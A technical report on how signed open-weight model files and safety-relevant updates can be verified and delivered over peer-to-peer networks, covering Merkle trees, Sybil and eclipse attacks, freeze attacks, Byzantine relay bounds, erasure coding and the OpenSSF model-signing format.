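# Integrity and delivery of signed model files over peer-to-peer networks

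## Background: signed files, untrusted relays and two ways to fail

A trained AI model is a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that training produced, and a few small ones describe how to load and run them. Publishers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, mostly put these files on a central hub such as Hugging Face, and each user downloads a copy from there. In a peer-to-peer network, a machine that has received all or part of a file passes it on to others, usually to reduce the amount of data the hub has to send. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) gives the example of a 130 GB model needed by 200 machines in one cluster. The hub has to send 26 TB if each machine downloads its own copy, but only about 130 GB if the machines share one.

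The drawback is that files may then pass through relays, machines that neither the publisher nor the receiver controls. A relay can alter a file or fail to pass it on. Cryptography gives the receiver a very good defence against alteration but almost none against non-delivery.

A failed delivery is usually a nuisance, since a user who cannot get a new chatbot keeps using the old one. It is worse when a deployed model stays unsafe until the file arrives. An artefact is a file or set of files that a publisher releases as a unit. It is safety-relevant if its arrival affects whether a deployed model is safe to use. Examples include corrected weights, safety classifiers and notices that revoke a bad version. A less obvious example is the rules file in *Governable AI* (2025), a proposal for holding AI systems to fixed rules. The component that enforces the rules must verify the file's signature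 whenever it loads or updates them. If an updated rules file never arrives, the system presumably continues under the old rules.

This report uses one example throughout. An operator runs an open-weight model together with a safety classifier, a smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The publisher has admitted that the classifier is faulty and has announced a signed replacement of 500 MB, which the operator's machine has to get through its eight peers. The size is realistic, since hf-torrent, a tool for sharing models over BitTorrent, lists the older language models BERT and GPT-2 at 440 MB and 548 MB. A company that keeps its weights closed would not have this problem in the same form because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, it can add content filters itself and controls every point of access. The publisher of an open-weight model can only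 release the fix, which must then reach each operator.

### Hashes, signatures, manifests and Merkle trees

The example here is a toy model with two files, a 1 KiB configuration file and a 64 KiB weights file (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same result, while changing a single byte gives a different one. If the function is sound, nobody can find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. Functions do not stay sound forever. According to *BitTorrent v2*, a post by the developers of the libtorrent library, the BitTorrent protocol began moving from the older SHA-1 to SHA-256 shortly after Google announced a SHA-1 collision.

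A hash can also serve as a file's name, called a content address. The receiver requests the file by its hash and checks the data it receives against that hash. According to *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2026), whether a chunk is correct in classic peer-to-peer networks does not depend on the peer that served it.

The receiver still needs the right hash, and a relay that can swap the file can also swap an unsigned hash sent with it. A digital signature lets the receiver detect such a swap. The publisher keeps a private key secret and distributes a matching public key. A signing algorithm computes the signature from the private key and the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but producing a matching signature requires the private key. *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, lists two assurances: the claimed signatory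 signed the information, and nobody has modified it since.

To check a signature, the receiver must already have the true public key, which is why The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, requires client programs to ship with trusted keys built in. A valid signature is no evidence that a file is good, since the operator's faulty classifier has one too.

If a publisher signed each file of a model separately, a relay could combine the configuration of one version with the weights of another, and both signatures would still be valid. The publisher instead signs a manifest, which lists the files and the hash of each. The toy model's manifest has two entries. The Update Framework also signs a list of hashes and sizes rather than the files themselves. The sizes let a client cut off a relay that sends an endless stream of data. Model publishers can use the signing tool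 from the model-signing project of the OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. Sigstore's post *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the tool.

A single hash for a large weights file is awkward when the file arrives in pieces from several peers. The receiver can check nothing until it has everything, and if the check fails, it does not know which piece was bad. A Merkle tree solves this. Split the toy weights file into four blocks of 16 KiB, hash each block to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, and then hash the hashes in pairs, where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end":

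- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)
- h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The manifest needs only the root. A peer that sends the third block also sends h4 and h12. The receiver hashes the block to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root. If they match, the block is genuine, since a peer would have to find a hash collision to pass off a false one.

BitTorrent v2 builds a tree of this kind for every file, with 16 KiB blocks at the bottom. The operator's 500 MB classifier would have 30,518 blocks and a tree 15 levels high, so a client could check any block against the root with 15 hashes, or 480 bytes. If a block is corrupt, the client only has to download that 16 KiB again, and according to libtorrent it can identify with certainty which peer sent the block.

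### Four ways to move a file

In a download swarm, the people who want a file also serve it. BitTorrent is the best-known case. *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification v2* (Cohen, 2008) describes how the publisher releases a small metadata file containing hashes and the address of a tracker, a server that gives each newcomer a list of peers. The newcomer requests pieces of the file from those peers, generally in random order. Once a piece has passed its hash check, the newcomer announces it to its peers and can serve it. In a swarm, the operator's eight peers would be eight other machines that have or want the same classifier.

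A gossip mesh spreads short messages quickly to every node. *GossipSub* (Vyzovitis, Napora and colleagues, 2020) describes one designed for the blockchain networks Filecoin and Ethereum. Each node keeps direct links to a limited number of peers, its mesh, and sends them every new message in full. Nodes outside the mesh are told only which messages exist, and a node that has missed one can request it. Filecoin's block messages are about 1.5 KB, so a mesh like this would suit a signed notice of the new classifier's release much better than the 500 MB file itself.

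A distributed hash table, or DHT, is an index without a central server. IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, uses one. Node identifiers and content addresses are numbers of the same kind, with a defined distance between them, and a node that holds a file sends a record saying so to the nodes closest to the file's address. *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* (2023) gives the number of these nodes as 20. A receiver asks them who has the file, then fetches it from the holder. The index nodes don't have to handle the file themselves, but they still count as relays because a receiver who cannot find out where a file is cannot fetch it.

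The fourth arrangement is a tree of relay servers. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of computers volunteered by outside contributors, which needed each new version of the weights promptly. The training servers sent each version to a layer of trusted relay servers, and the contributors' computers downloaded it from there in fragments. The team considered letting contributors pass weights directly to one another but decided against it, partly because this would reveal each contributor's network address to the others, some of whom might attack it.

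None of these four was built for safety-relevant artefacts, and as of October 2026 there is no public sign of a deployed peer-to-peer network that was, though a small or private one could easily go unnoticed. Networks for model weights in general do exist. The news site AI-Radar reports on Noema Atlas, an open-source network that moves weights directly between machines. Its makers offer it as an answer to the risk that a government restricts what a central hub can distribute. Researchers have measured relay attacks mainly in networks that carry blockchain messages or ordinary files, so most of the evidence about delivery has to come from those networks. The attacks work in much the same way on model files, since a relay can drop a 500 MB classifier as easily as a 1.5 KB message. Findings about timing are less applicable, because Ethereum's design gives a block 12 seconds to spread, whereas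 a classifier that arrives an hour late is still useful.

### Sybil identities and eclipse

Joining an open network takes almost no effort, so one party can join many times and pose as many separate participants, known as Sybil identities. Vyzovitis and colleagues call these the most common form of attack on peer-to-peer networks, and one that generally takes few resources unless newcomers have to solve a cryptographic puzzle. Having eight peers is therefore less reassuring for the operator, because if one attacker controls all eight, they amount to a single peer for the purpose of delivery.

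In an eclipse, the attacker surrounds a node with malicious peers, so that the node sees only as much of the network as the attacker lets through. If all eight of the operator's peers are malicious, the attacker can keep the replacement from the operator even if thousands of honest machines elsewhere hold it. An attacker can also eclipse a file's index entry without touching the operator's connections. *Content Censorship in the InterPlanetary File System* describes an attack in which the attacker generates at least 20 identities closer to the file's address than any honest node. New records about the file and requests for its location then go to the attacker's nodes, which drop the records and answer the requests with empty messages.

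### Corruption, withholding and freeze

Corruption means that a relay passes on something other than what the publisher signed. The operator can detect it using only the file, the signed manifest and the public key, without trusting any peer or asking a second one.

Withholding means that a relay fails to pass on a file or passes it on late, and the operator has nothing to check. If all eight peers reply that they do not have the replacement, or start to send it and stall, the cause could be malicious relays, a congested network, or a publisher who has announced the replacement but not yet released it. Even an outright refusal can be innocent. BitTorrent peers routinely "choke" one another, the protocol's term for temporarily sending no data, and Cohen gives ordinary reasons for it, such as limiting simultaneous uploads and favouring peers that upload in return.

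Feist (2019), in *Primer on data availability checks*, describes the same difficulty for blockchains, where the producers of a block may publish its header but withhold some of the data. An honest node that cannot get the data can raise an alarm, but it cannot prove that the alarm is justified, because it is impossible to prove that data is unavailable. If a second node hears the alarm and then finds the data, it cannot tell whether the producer uploaded the data only after the alarm, the alarm was false, or the network lost the data for a while. The network therefore has no fair way to punish either party. A recipient of signed data can use the signature as evidence before a third party, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) notes, but an operator whose file never arrived has no evidence to show.

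Feist's remedy is to test for availability by downloading samples. If less than half of the data is available, a node that requests 100 random chunks will get all of them with a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. However, he assumes that the network may lose data but does not adaptively censor it. That assumption fails for an operator surrounded by malicious peers, who receives no samples and cannot tell why.

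When receivers check the files they download, a relay that corrupts a file has the same effect as one that withholds it, except that the corrupted download also uses up time and bandwidth. Jaghouar and colleagues had each contributor's machine compute the SHA-256 hash of the weights it had assembled and discard them if the hash was wrong. The machine then moved on to the next version instead of retrying, because a second download would probably have finished after the failed version had gone stale. A relay could therefore make a machine miss a whole version by damaging one fragment.

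A receiver wastes less time on corrupt data if it can verify a file in small pieces. Suppose the operator already has the manifest and a 100 Mbit/s connection, which can download the 500 MB file in 40 seconds, and seven of the eight peers send corrupt data. If the manifest has one hash for the whole file, and the operator tries the peers one at a time and reaches the honest one last, the operator spends 280 seconds downloading corrupt copies. With a Merkle tree over 16 KiB blocks, the operator can identify each bad peer from its first block. The seven bad blocks total 112 KiB and take about a hundredth of a second to transfer, and the operator can drop all seven peers with certainty. Seven peers that send nothing are harder to handle, because the operator has to choose how long to wait for each, and a short limit will also cut off honest peers on slow connections. An attacker who understands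 this therefore has good reason to send nothing rather than corrupt data.

Another weak point is that a check on the file does not cover information about where the file is. *Active Sybil Attack and Efficient Defense Strategy in IPFS DHT* (2025) presents an attack in which malicious index nodes give well-formed but false answers that make the main IPFS program end its search too early. The receiver fails to find the file, even though it never receives forged data.

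In a freeze, which lies between corruption and withholding, the relays hold back the newest version and keep serving an old one whose signature is still valid. The operator asks for the latest manifest, receives the one for the faulty classifier, and finds that its signature is valid. The operator would see the same thing if there were no update. The Update Framework's *Security* page distinguishes a freeze from a rollback, in which the attacker presents files older than those the client has already seen. A client can refuse a rollback by remembering the highest version number it has accepted, but this doesn't stop a freeze, because the client has never seen a version newer than the one being served.

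An expiry date in the signed metadata helps because, once it passes, the operator notices that updates are being withheld, so a freeze cannot go undetected indefinitely. The specification of The Update Framework states that an attacker who can intercept a client's traffic can always deny service, and it requires only that the client detect that it cannot update. The operator must decide whether to keep the model running behind a faulty classifier or shut it down until the replacement arrives.

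## How many honest relays delivery requires

An expiry date lets the operator notice that an update is missing, but receiving the update requires an honest path, a chain of relays from the publisher to the operator in which every relay passes the file on unaltered. One such path is enough for a signed file. It is hard to ensure that one exists when the operator does not know which relays are malicious.

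### Five paths or three

Two paths are disjoint if they share no relay. If the operator's eight peers all download the classifier from the same upstream machine, the operator has only one disjoint path.

Dolev's *The Byzantine generals strike again* (1982) shows when the honest machines in a network can agree on a message even if the others lie and collude. They can do so if and only if the malicious machines number less than a third of all machines and less than half of the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of machines whose removal splits the network. The one-third limit applies when the sender may also be lying. If the sender is honest, the connectivity condition is enough, as *Multi-hop Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Honest Dealer Made Practical* (2019) explains. A network with connectivity k has at least k disjoint paths between any two machines, so tolerating f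 malicious relays requires 2f + 1 disjoint paths.

Suppose two relays are malicious, so f = 2, and the publisher sends the hash of the new classifier without a signature. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) describes a procedure in which the receiver accepts a value once f + 1 copies from disjoint paths agree, which here means three. Over five disjoint paths, the malicious relays can falsify at most two copies, and the other three are correct and match. Over four, the receiver may get two copies of one hash and two of another, and cannot tell which pair is false.

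Signatures make this vote unnecessary. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved that if nobody can forge a signature, an honest sender's message reaches every receiver connected to the sender by a path of honest machines, however many malicious machines there are. Signed files therefore need f + 1 disjoint paths, because f malicious relays can block f paths but no more. With f = 2, three paths are enough.

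Dolev and Strong (1982) also arrived at f + 1 in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, using a different approach. They showed that any f + 1 machines are enough to relay signed messages for everyone else, assuming every machine has a reliable direct link to every other. A publisher could apply this by naming three relay servers run by unrelated organisations, if it is confident that no more than two will fail or cheat.

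A signature thus eliminates the f extra paths a receiver would otherwise need to outvote forgeries. No signature scheme can reduce the remaining f + 1, which are needed because malicious relays can withhold the file. If the operator's eight peers do lie on disjoint paths, the operator can tolerate three malicious peers without signatures and seven with them.

Dolev's proofs assume that every machine knows the list of members, that an honest relay passes a message on within a known time, and that there is a known upper limit f on the number of malicious machines. An open network doesn't meet these assumptions. The time limit matters least here. Dolev notes that, for an honest sender using planned routes, it is enough that messages arrive eventually, and *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Incomplete Networks* (2020) shows that agreement without timing bounds also requires a connectivity of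 2f + 1. But without a time limit, the operator is guaranteed delivery only eventually, not by a particular time.

Knowing the list of members matters more than knowing how the network is wired. In Dolev's algorithm, each relay adds to the message the name of the neighbour that sent it, so machines do not need to know the wiring. A forged copy then carries the name of at least one malicious machine, so f malicious machines cannot produce f + 1 forgeries that look independent. This works only if a machine cannot invent new names for itself.

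An operator without signatures must know the limit f to decide how many matching copies to demand. Signatures let the operator recognise the right file without knowing f, but the operator still cannot know whether eight peers are enough to get it.

### Choosing peers at random

Nobody can know f in a network that anyone may join, so it is easier to work with the fraction q of candidates that are malicious. If the operator picks d peers independently at random, the probability that all of them are malicious is q^d. To keep this probability below 1%, d must be greater than ln(0.01)/ln(q).

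| Malicious share of candidates, q | Peers needed to stay below 1% | Chance that all of eight peers are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 44 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 459 | 92% |

An operator with eight random peers is very likely to have at least one honest peer if half of the candidates are honest, but much less likely to if only one in ten is. Even at q = 0.5, if 10,000 operators run the model with eight random peers each, about 39 of them will have only malicious peers.

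The operator can improve the odds by changing peers. One honest peer is enough if it stays connected long enough to send 500 MB, so trying six independent sets of eight peers gives the same odds as trying 48 peers at once. At q = 0.9, this lowers the chance of never meeting an honest peer from 43% to 0.6%. Changing peers takes time, but delay matters less for a classifier than for a blockchain's blocks.

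All of this assumes that the attacker cannot influence the draw. If the operator learns of new candidates from its current peers, malicious peers can recommend one another, so q should be the malicious share of the candidates the operator hears about. That share can also be high when few candidates are suitable. For example, nodes running Libre Relay, a variant of Bitcoin's node software, look for peers with the same relay policy and can end up connected to impostors. GossipSub scores peers so that it can drop badly behaved ones, but scoring helps only after a peer has misbehaved in a way that the node can observe.

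### The price of an identity

In a network with 1,000 honest candidates, an attacker needs 1,000 false identities to reach q = 0.5, 9,000 to reach 0.9 and 99,000 to reach 0.99. Going from 9,000 to 99,000 multiplies the attacker's identities by 11, and the number of peers the operator needs rises by almost as much, from 44 to 459. The outcome therefore depends on whether creating an identity takes the attacker more resources than opening a connection takes the operator. Creating an identity takes almost no resources if it only requires generating a new key pair.

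Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that this problem has no practical solution in a large network without a trusted authority. His model favors honest machines by guaranteeing that every message between them arrives. Even so, without such an authority, a machine can find out whether two strangers are distinct only by testing them itself or by relying on the word of strangers it has already accepted.

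A test of whether identities belong to separate machines has to require something that one machine cannot do twice at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with 50 times that machine's computing power can pass as 50 machines. The tester must also test everyone simultaneously. Otherwise the attacker can solve a puzzle for one identity and then reuse the same computer for the next, without limit. Storage is a partial exception, because a tester can give each identity a large amount of unique data to store and keep requesting random excerpts. But the test only works if the data fills most of the machine's storage, which leaves little for useful work.

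Vouching makes matters worse. If the operator accepts anyone vouched for by three accepted identities, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can add as many more as it likes. The honest machines would also have to run their tests at the same time, since an attacker could otherwise reuse the same resources for each group of testers. Douceur concludes that a large network cannot realistically meet these conditions.

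Under his argument, tests of resources such as computing power can still limit how many machines an attacker poses as. If everyone must solve a puzzle at the same time, an attacker with the computing power of 50 machines can pose as 50 machines but not as 50,000. That may well be enough protection against someone with a rented server, though perhaps not against a wealthy attacker.

The alternative is an authority that certifies identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but the authority has to ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no method for this. Some networks rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a system that derives identities from internet addresses depends on whoever allocates the addresses, and Douceur warns that a seemingly unrelated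 change in allocation can undermine it.

In a network for model files, the publisher is an obvious candidate for the role, since every receiver already trusts its key. The publisher could sign certificates for a few dozen relays whose owners it has checked, and the operator could reserve some of its eight places for them. This would give up some of the openness that draws people to peer-to-peer networks, and a government that can pressure the publisher could also influence which relays it certifies.

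### Honest peers with no route to the publisher

An honest peer does not help if all of its other connections lead to malicious machines. Delivery requires a path on which every relay is honest, which is the condition from Lamport and colleagues.

A random network gives a rough idea of how often this goes wrong. Suppose that honest machines link to one another at random and have c honest neighbours each on average. In a large network, if c is greater than 1, one big connected group forms, the core, and the remaining honest machines sit in small islands. Let S be the share of honest machines in the core. A machine is outside the core only if none of its honest neighbours is inside. On average it has cS neighbours inside, and in a random network the chance of having none is then exp(−cS). Since the share outside is also 1 − S,

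S = 1 − exp(−cS).

No simple formula gives S, but repeated substitution into the equation finds it numerically. For c = 2, starting from S = 1 gives 0.865, then 0.823, then 0.807, and the values settle at about 0.797. In the table, honest machines are assumed to have eight peers on average, some of them malicious.

| Malicious share of peers | Average honest neighbours, c | No honest neighbour | Outside the core |
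|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 62.5% | 3 | 5% | 6% |
| 75% | 2 | 14% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 45% | practically all |

At c = 5, about 99% of honest machines are in the core, and nearly all of the others have no honest neighbour, so the operator can rely mostly on the q^d formula. The core holds about 94% of honest machines at c = 3 and about 80% at c = 2, where roughly 7% have an honest neighbour but cannot reach the core. In the last row, c is below 1 and there is no core. More than half of the honest machines still have an honest neighbour, but the file reaches only the islands that the publisher connects to directly.

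Real networks are not random graphs. Many clients replace lost connections until they have a set number, which leaves fewer machines isolated than the equation predicts. But an attacker who concentrates on one region or one operator can isolate more. If the publisher first sends the file to many machines in different parts of the network, they are much less likely to all lie outside the core.

### Whole copies or coded pieces

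So far each relay has held the entire file. A network can also spread a file over many holders, so the operator needs several honest ones instead of one. In erasure coding, the publisher turns the file's b pieces into a larger number of coded pieces, any b of which are enough to rebuild the file. *Erasure Code Replication Revisited*, by Lin, Chiu and Lee, compares this with keeping whole copies. The paper considers offline machines, but a holder that refuses to send its piece has the same effect, and the formulas still apply if the network picks holders independently at random.

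In this example, the 500 MB classifier can use 1 GB of storage in total. Half of the possible holders are malicious and withhold whatever they store.

- Split the file into ten pieces and give each to two holders. A piece is lost if both its holders are malicious, which has a probability of 1/4. All ten pieces survive with probability 0.75^10, or about 6%.
- Code the ten pieces into twenty and give each to a different holder. The operator needs at least ten honest holders out of twenty, which has a probability of about 59%.
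- Give a whole copy to each of two holders. At least one is honest with a probability of 75%.

Coding does much better than splitting because any ten pieces are enough to rebuild the file, whereas splitting requires at least one copy of every piece. The two whole copies do even better at q = 0.5, but the ranking changes with q.

| Malicious share of holders | Ten pieces, two copies each | Any ten of twenty coded pieces | Two whole copies |
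|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 50% | 6% | 59% | 75% |
| 80% | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 36% |

Lin and colleagues find that coding a file into many pieces is worthwhile when the share of available holders exceeds 1/S, where S is the total amount stored across the network divided by the file's size. In this example, the threshold is one half. With many holders, the share that responds stays close to the average, so recovery is almost certain when the average is above the threshold and almost impossible when it is below.

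Such a sharp threshold is a problem when the true share of available holders is unknown. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a network stores three times the file's size and estimates that 35% of holders are available, just above the threshold of 33%. If that estimate is off by 10%, the true figure could be below the threshold. Lin and colleagues consider whole copies safer in such cases. Their advice probably applies even more to malicious holders, since an attacker who can easily create identities can deliberately push the share of honest holders below the threshold. A 500 MB classifier is small enough for every relay to keep whole. A 130 GB set of weights may be too large for that, and coding becomes more attractive if the holders are known and mostly reliable.

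### Why each coded piece needs its own check

The 59% figure assumes that malicious holders send nothing. If they send false pieces instead, and the signed manifest contains only a hash of the finished file, the operator cannot check each piece separately. With ten true and ten false pieces, only one of the 184,756 possible choices of ten pieces yields the right file.

Some decoders can find false pieces by looking for inconsistencies, but this uses up redundancy. When any k pieces determine the file, a receiver facing f false ones needs k + 2f pieces to be sure of the result. If it can check each piece and discard the false ones, it needs only k + f. The code that needs any ten of its twenty pieces therefore tolerates ten missing pieces but only five false ones. Sending whole copies is the case k = 1, where the formulas give 2f + 1 and f + 1, the same numbers as for disjoint paths.

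With a fixed code, the publisher can simply hash all twenty coded pieces and list the hashes in the signed manifest. Krohn, Freedman and Mazières (2004), in *On-the-Fly Verification of Rateless Erasure Codes for Efficient Content Distribution*, dealt with the harder case of rateless codes. Any relay that has the file can use a rateless code to make a practically endless supply of new coded pieces, each the sum of some of the file's blocks, so the publisher cannot hash them all in advance.

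One false piece can spoil others. Suppose the operator receives b1, b1 + b2 and b2 + b3, and the second is false. Subtracting b1 from it gives a wrong b2, and subtracting that from the third piece gives a wrong b3, even though the third piece was genuine. The operator could keep false blocks out of later steps by checking each block against its hash as soon as it is decoded, but most blocks can be decoded only at the end. In tests by Krohn and colleagues with a file of 10,000 blocks, a receiver could recover only 6.8% of the file from 9,000 coded pieces, and about 30% from 10,000. An attacker could therefore waste most of a long download before the receiver noticed.

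One solution is a hash function for which h(b1 + b2) = h(b1) × h(b2), where the multiplication is modulo a large prime. The publisher signs the hashes of the original blocks. When a piece labeled as b2 + b3 arrives, the receiver multiplies the signed hashes of b2 and b3 and compares the result with the hash of the piece. The hashes take up less than 1% of the file's size. Checking is slower than with an ordinary hash. On a 3 GHz Pentium 4, the scheme processed 7.6 MB per second in batches, compared with 56 MB per second for SHA-1.

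Even this does not guarantee that the file arrives. A malicious relay can send only genuine pieces but leave out, for example, every piece that contains b7. All the checks succeed and the download appears to make progress, but the receiver can never complete the file from that relay's pieces. Krohn and colleagues left this attack as an open problem. It does not work against the code with ten pieces out of twenty, because every piece is equally useful. A relay can stop the file there only by withholding pieces outright.

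## The OpenSSF format for signing models

A signature helps the operator only if the publisher and the operator agree on what it covers and how to check it. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a shared format for this purpose. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of the software library in April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presented the format itself in June, so that other programs could produce and check the same signatures.

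### From model files to a signed bundle

Suppose the replacement classifier consists of three files: 500 MB of weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the model's input units. The publisher runs a single command on the folder containing them. By default, the program hashes each file as a whole, but it can also split large files into shards and hash each shard separately. The default shard size is 1 GB, according to Sigstore's *Releases* page. The program then builds the manifest from the file paths and hashes.

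Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers around the manifest. The innermost is an in-toto statement, a standard record for claims about software. An envelope holds this statement and the signature over it. The outermost layer is the Sigstore bundle, named after an open-source project for signing software. It adds what a receiver needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

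The program saves all this in one small file, `model.sig`, next to the model. Because the signature is detached, the model files stay unchanged. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that putting the signature inside the model would require changes to an ever-growing number of model formats.

After the download, the operator's program checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files on disk, builds a second manifest from the hashes and compares the two. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) notes that verification, unlike signing, has no sensible default settings. The operator has to specify whose signature to expect, because a relay can alter a classifier and sign it with its own key, which also produces a valid signature.

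Like any check on whole files, this one cannot show which of the eight peers sent a bad part. Sharding doesn't help because the file is smaller than one default shard. The operator could download the files with BitTorrent v2, which checks each block, and then use OMS to confirm that they came from the publisher.

### Key pairs, certificates and Sigstore

The simplest option is a plain key pair, but anyone who steals the private key can sign files in the publisher's name without leaving a public trace. The library also supports hardware devices that hold the key, so the publisher does not have to store it in an ordinary file.

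A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named party. An operator who trusts the authority that issued it can accept new keys from the publisher without obtaining each one separately. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from NVIDIA's server. An operator should not take it from a relay, which could supply a false certificate and a matching signature.

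The library's default is Sigstore, which spares the publisher from storing a key at all:

1. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated build system can identify itself instead.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties this identity to a fresh key. It is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest, and a public log records the signature and the certificate. The log is append-only, meaning that nobody can remove or change an entry.
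4. The bundle receives the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

The log entry's timestamp shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so receivers can still check the signature after the certificate has expired. To check it, they specify the identity they expect and the login provider. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to expect the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

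Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can obtain a genuine certificate. The public log doesn't prevent this misuse, but signers can detect it by monitoring the log for their own identity, as Sigstore advises. The log also reduces privacy. Sigstore's tool for signing container images warns that the signer's email address may enter the log, and Sigstore says nobody can remove it later. A publisher who wants to stay anonymous may prefer a plain key.

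### Three altered downloads

In the first case, a relay changes some of the classifier's weights. The signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest is unchanged, but the hash of the weights file no longer matches, so verification fails. If the relay also edits the manifest to match, the signature becomes invalid. If it then signs the edited manifest with its own key, verification fails because the signature does not come from the publisher the operator specified. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) considers a malicious hub that supplies a signature from a different model, which checking the hashes also detects.

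Red Hat demonstrated the check on an IBM Granite model. Verification succeeded after signing, then failed with the error "Signature mismatch" after the tester deleted the configuration file, so the check detects missing files as well as changed ones.

In the second case, the relay delivers the three genuine files and adds a fourth, which might be another set of weights in the pickle format. A pickle file can run code when a program loads it, and Google (2025) lists attacks that hide code in a saved model among the risks to AI models. By default the check fails, because the folder contains four files and the manifest lists three.

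Version 1.1.0 added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that turns this protection off, which is convenient when other software leaves harmless files in the folder. But with the option on, the altered download passes verification, and the operator is safe only if the program that runs the classifier never opens the fourth file. The same version also added to the signature a list of files that the publisher chose to leave unsigned, which the receiver's program can skip automatically. A relay can alter those files freely. That is harmless if the model doesn't use them, but if the publisher excluded a script that runs when the model loads, a relay could change code that the receiver runs.

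In the third case, the relay alters the weights and deletes `model.sig`. The verification command needs a signature file, so an operator who runs it will notice something is wrong. But the operator doesn't have to run it, and the classifier loads without a signature. An operator who concludes that this publisher doesn't sign its models will install the altered version, without the relay having to break any cryptography.

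The operator's defence is to establish before the download that the publisher signs everything, and then reject any file from that publisher that lacks a valid signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a contributor to the project on GitHub, recommends the same approach for other signed records that accompany a model. Receivers can guard against the deletion of those records by requiring them in their own policies.

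A rule that rejects unsigned models lets a relay block a genuine classifier by stripping its signature, which has the same effect as withholding the model. The signature file for a three-file model is tiny compared with 500 MB, so the publisher can send it directly to every operator and leave only the large files for peers to deliver.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that can enforce the rule in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on clusters of machines. The add-on checks the model before a program that uses it starts, and blocks the program if the check fails. It does this only for programs that have a particular label when they are created, so if someone forgets the label, the model isn't checked. Its developers classed it as alpha software when they presented it.

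Automatic checks also depend on the checking program working correctly. The first stable version of the command-line tool had a bug that made it report success even when verification failed. A script that relied on that result would have accepted the altered weights in the first case. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### What a valid signature does not prove

The signature covers the in-toto statement, so what a receiver can learn from it depends on what the statement contains. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields: the statement's type, its subjects, the predicate's type, and the predicate itself, which holds further information. None of them is dedicated to version order, expiry or revocation. The predicate could hold such information, and Maruseac and colleagues mention the model version as a possible later addition. In version 1.1.1, however, the signing function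 in Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* takes only the locations of the model and the signature, along with settings for keys and hashing, and has no argument for a version number or an expiry date.

OMS therefore offers no protection against a freeze. If the relays keep serving the faulty classifier with its original signature, every hash matches and verification succeeds. Sigstore signatures can be verified indefinitely, even though the certificates behind them are short-lived. The Update Framework, by contrast, puts an expiry date in its signed metadata.

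The timestamps in Sigstore's log could help a little. An operator could stop a rollback by refusing any classifier signed earlier than the one already installed. The operator could also search the log for newer entries under the publisher's identity, though this requires a connection to the log that the relays do not control. A newer entry might concern some other model, but it would give the operator a reason to ask the publisher.

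Revoking one bad classifier is harder still. A certificate authority can revoke the publisher's certificate, but this withdraws trust in the publisher's key for good models too. The classifier's entry can't be removed from the log, which is append-only. The publisher can sign a separate notice that the classifier is unsafe, but relays can withhold the notice too. ralphbean argues that other kinds of claims belong in separate files, so that new ones, such as the results of a security scan, can be added without invalidating the model's signature. This design is reasonable for audits, but if it is used for revocation, the old signature remains valid for anyone who never receives the notice.

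CoSAI acknowledges that signing also does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Publishers can, however, sign claims about these properties, such as a benchmark score. A receiver then knows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may still be false. CoSAI says receivers can stop trusting a publisher caught making false claims, but this helps only after someone has discovered that a claim is false.

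The timing of the signature also matters. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signature would also cover any change an insider made between training and signing. For this reason, CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and considers a second signature at publication worthwhile. *Atlas*, by Spoczynski and colleagues, goes further and proposes signed records of each stage from data preparation to deployment. It describes model signing as a crucial building block for this system, but one that does not track a model's history by itself.

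These checks assume that the publisher still controls its key. An attacker who steals the private key can sign a malicious classifier that passes every check. Once the publisher discovers the theft, it has to tell receivers to reject the old key, through a channel they can trust without that key. If the attacker instead took over a Sigstore account, the log helps the publisher find the false signatures, but receivers will continue to accept them until someone tells them which ones are false.

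### Who signs and who checks

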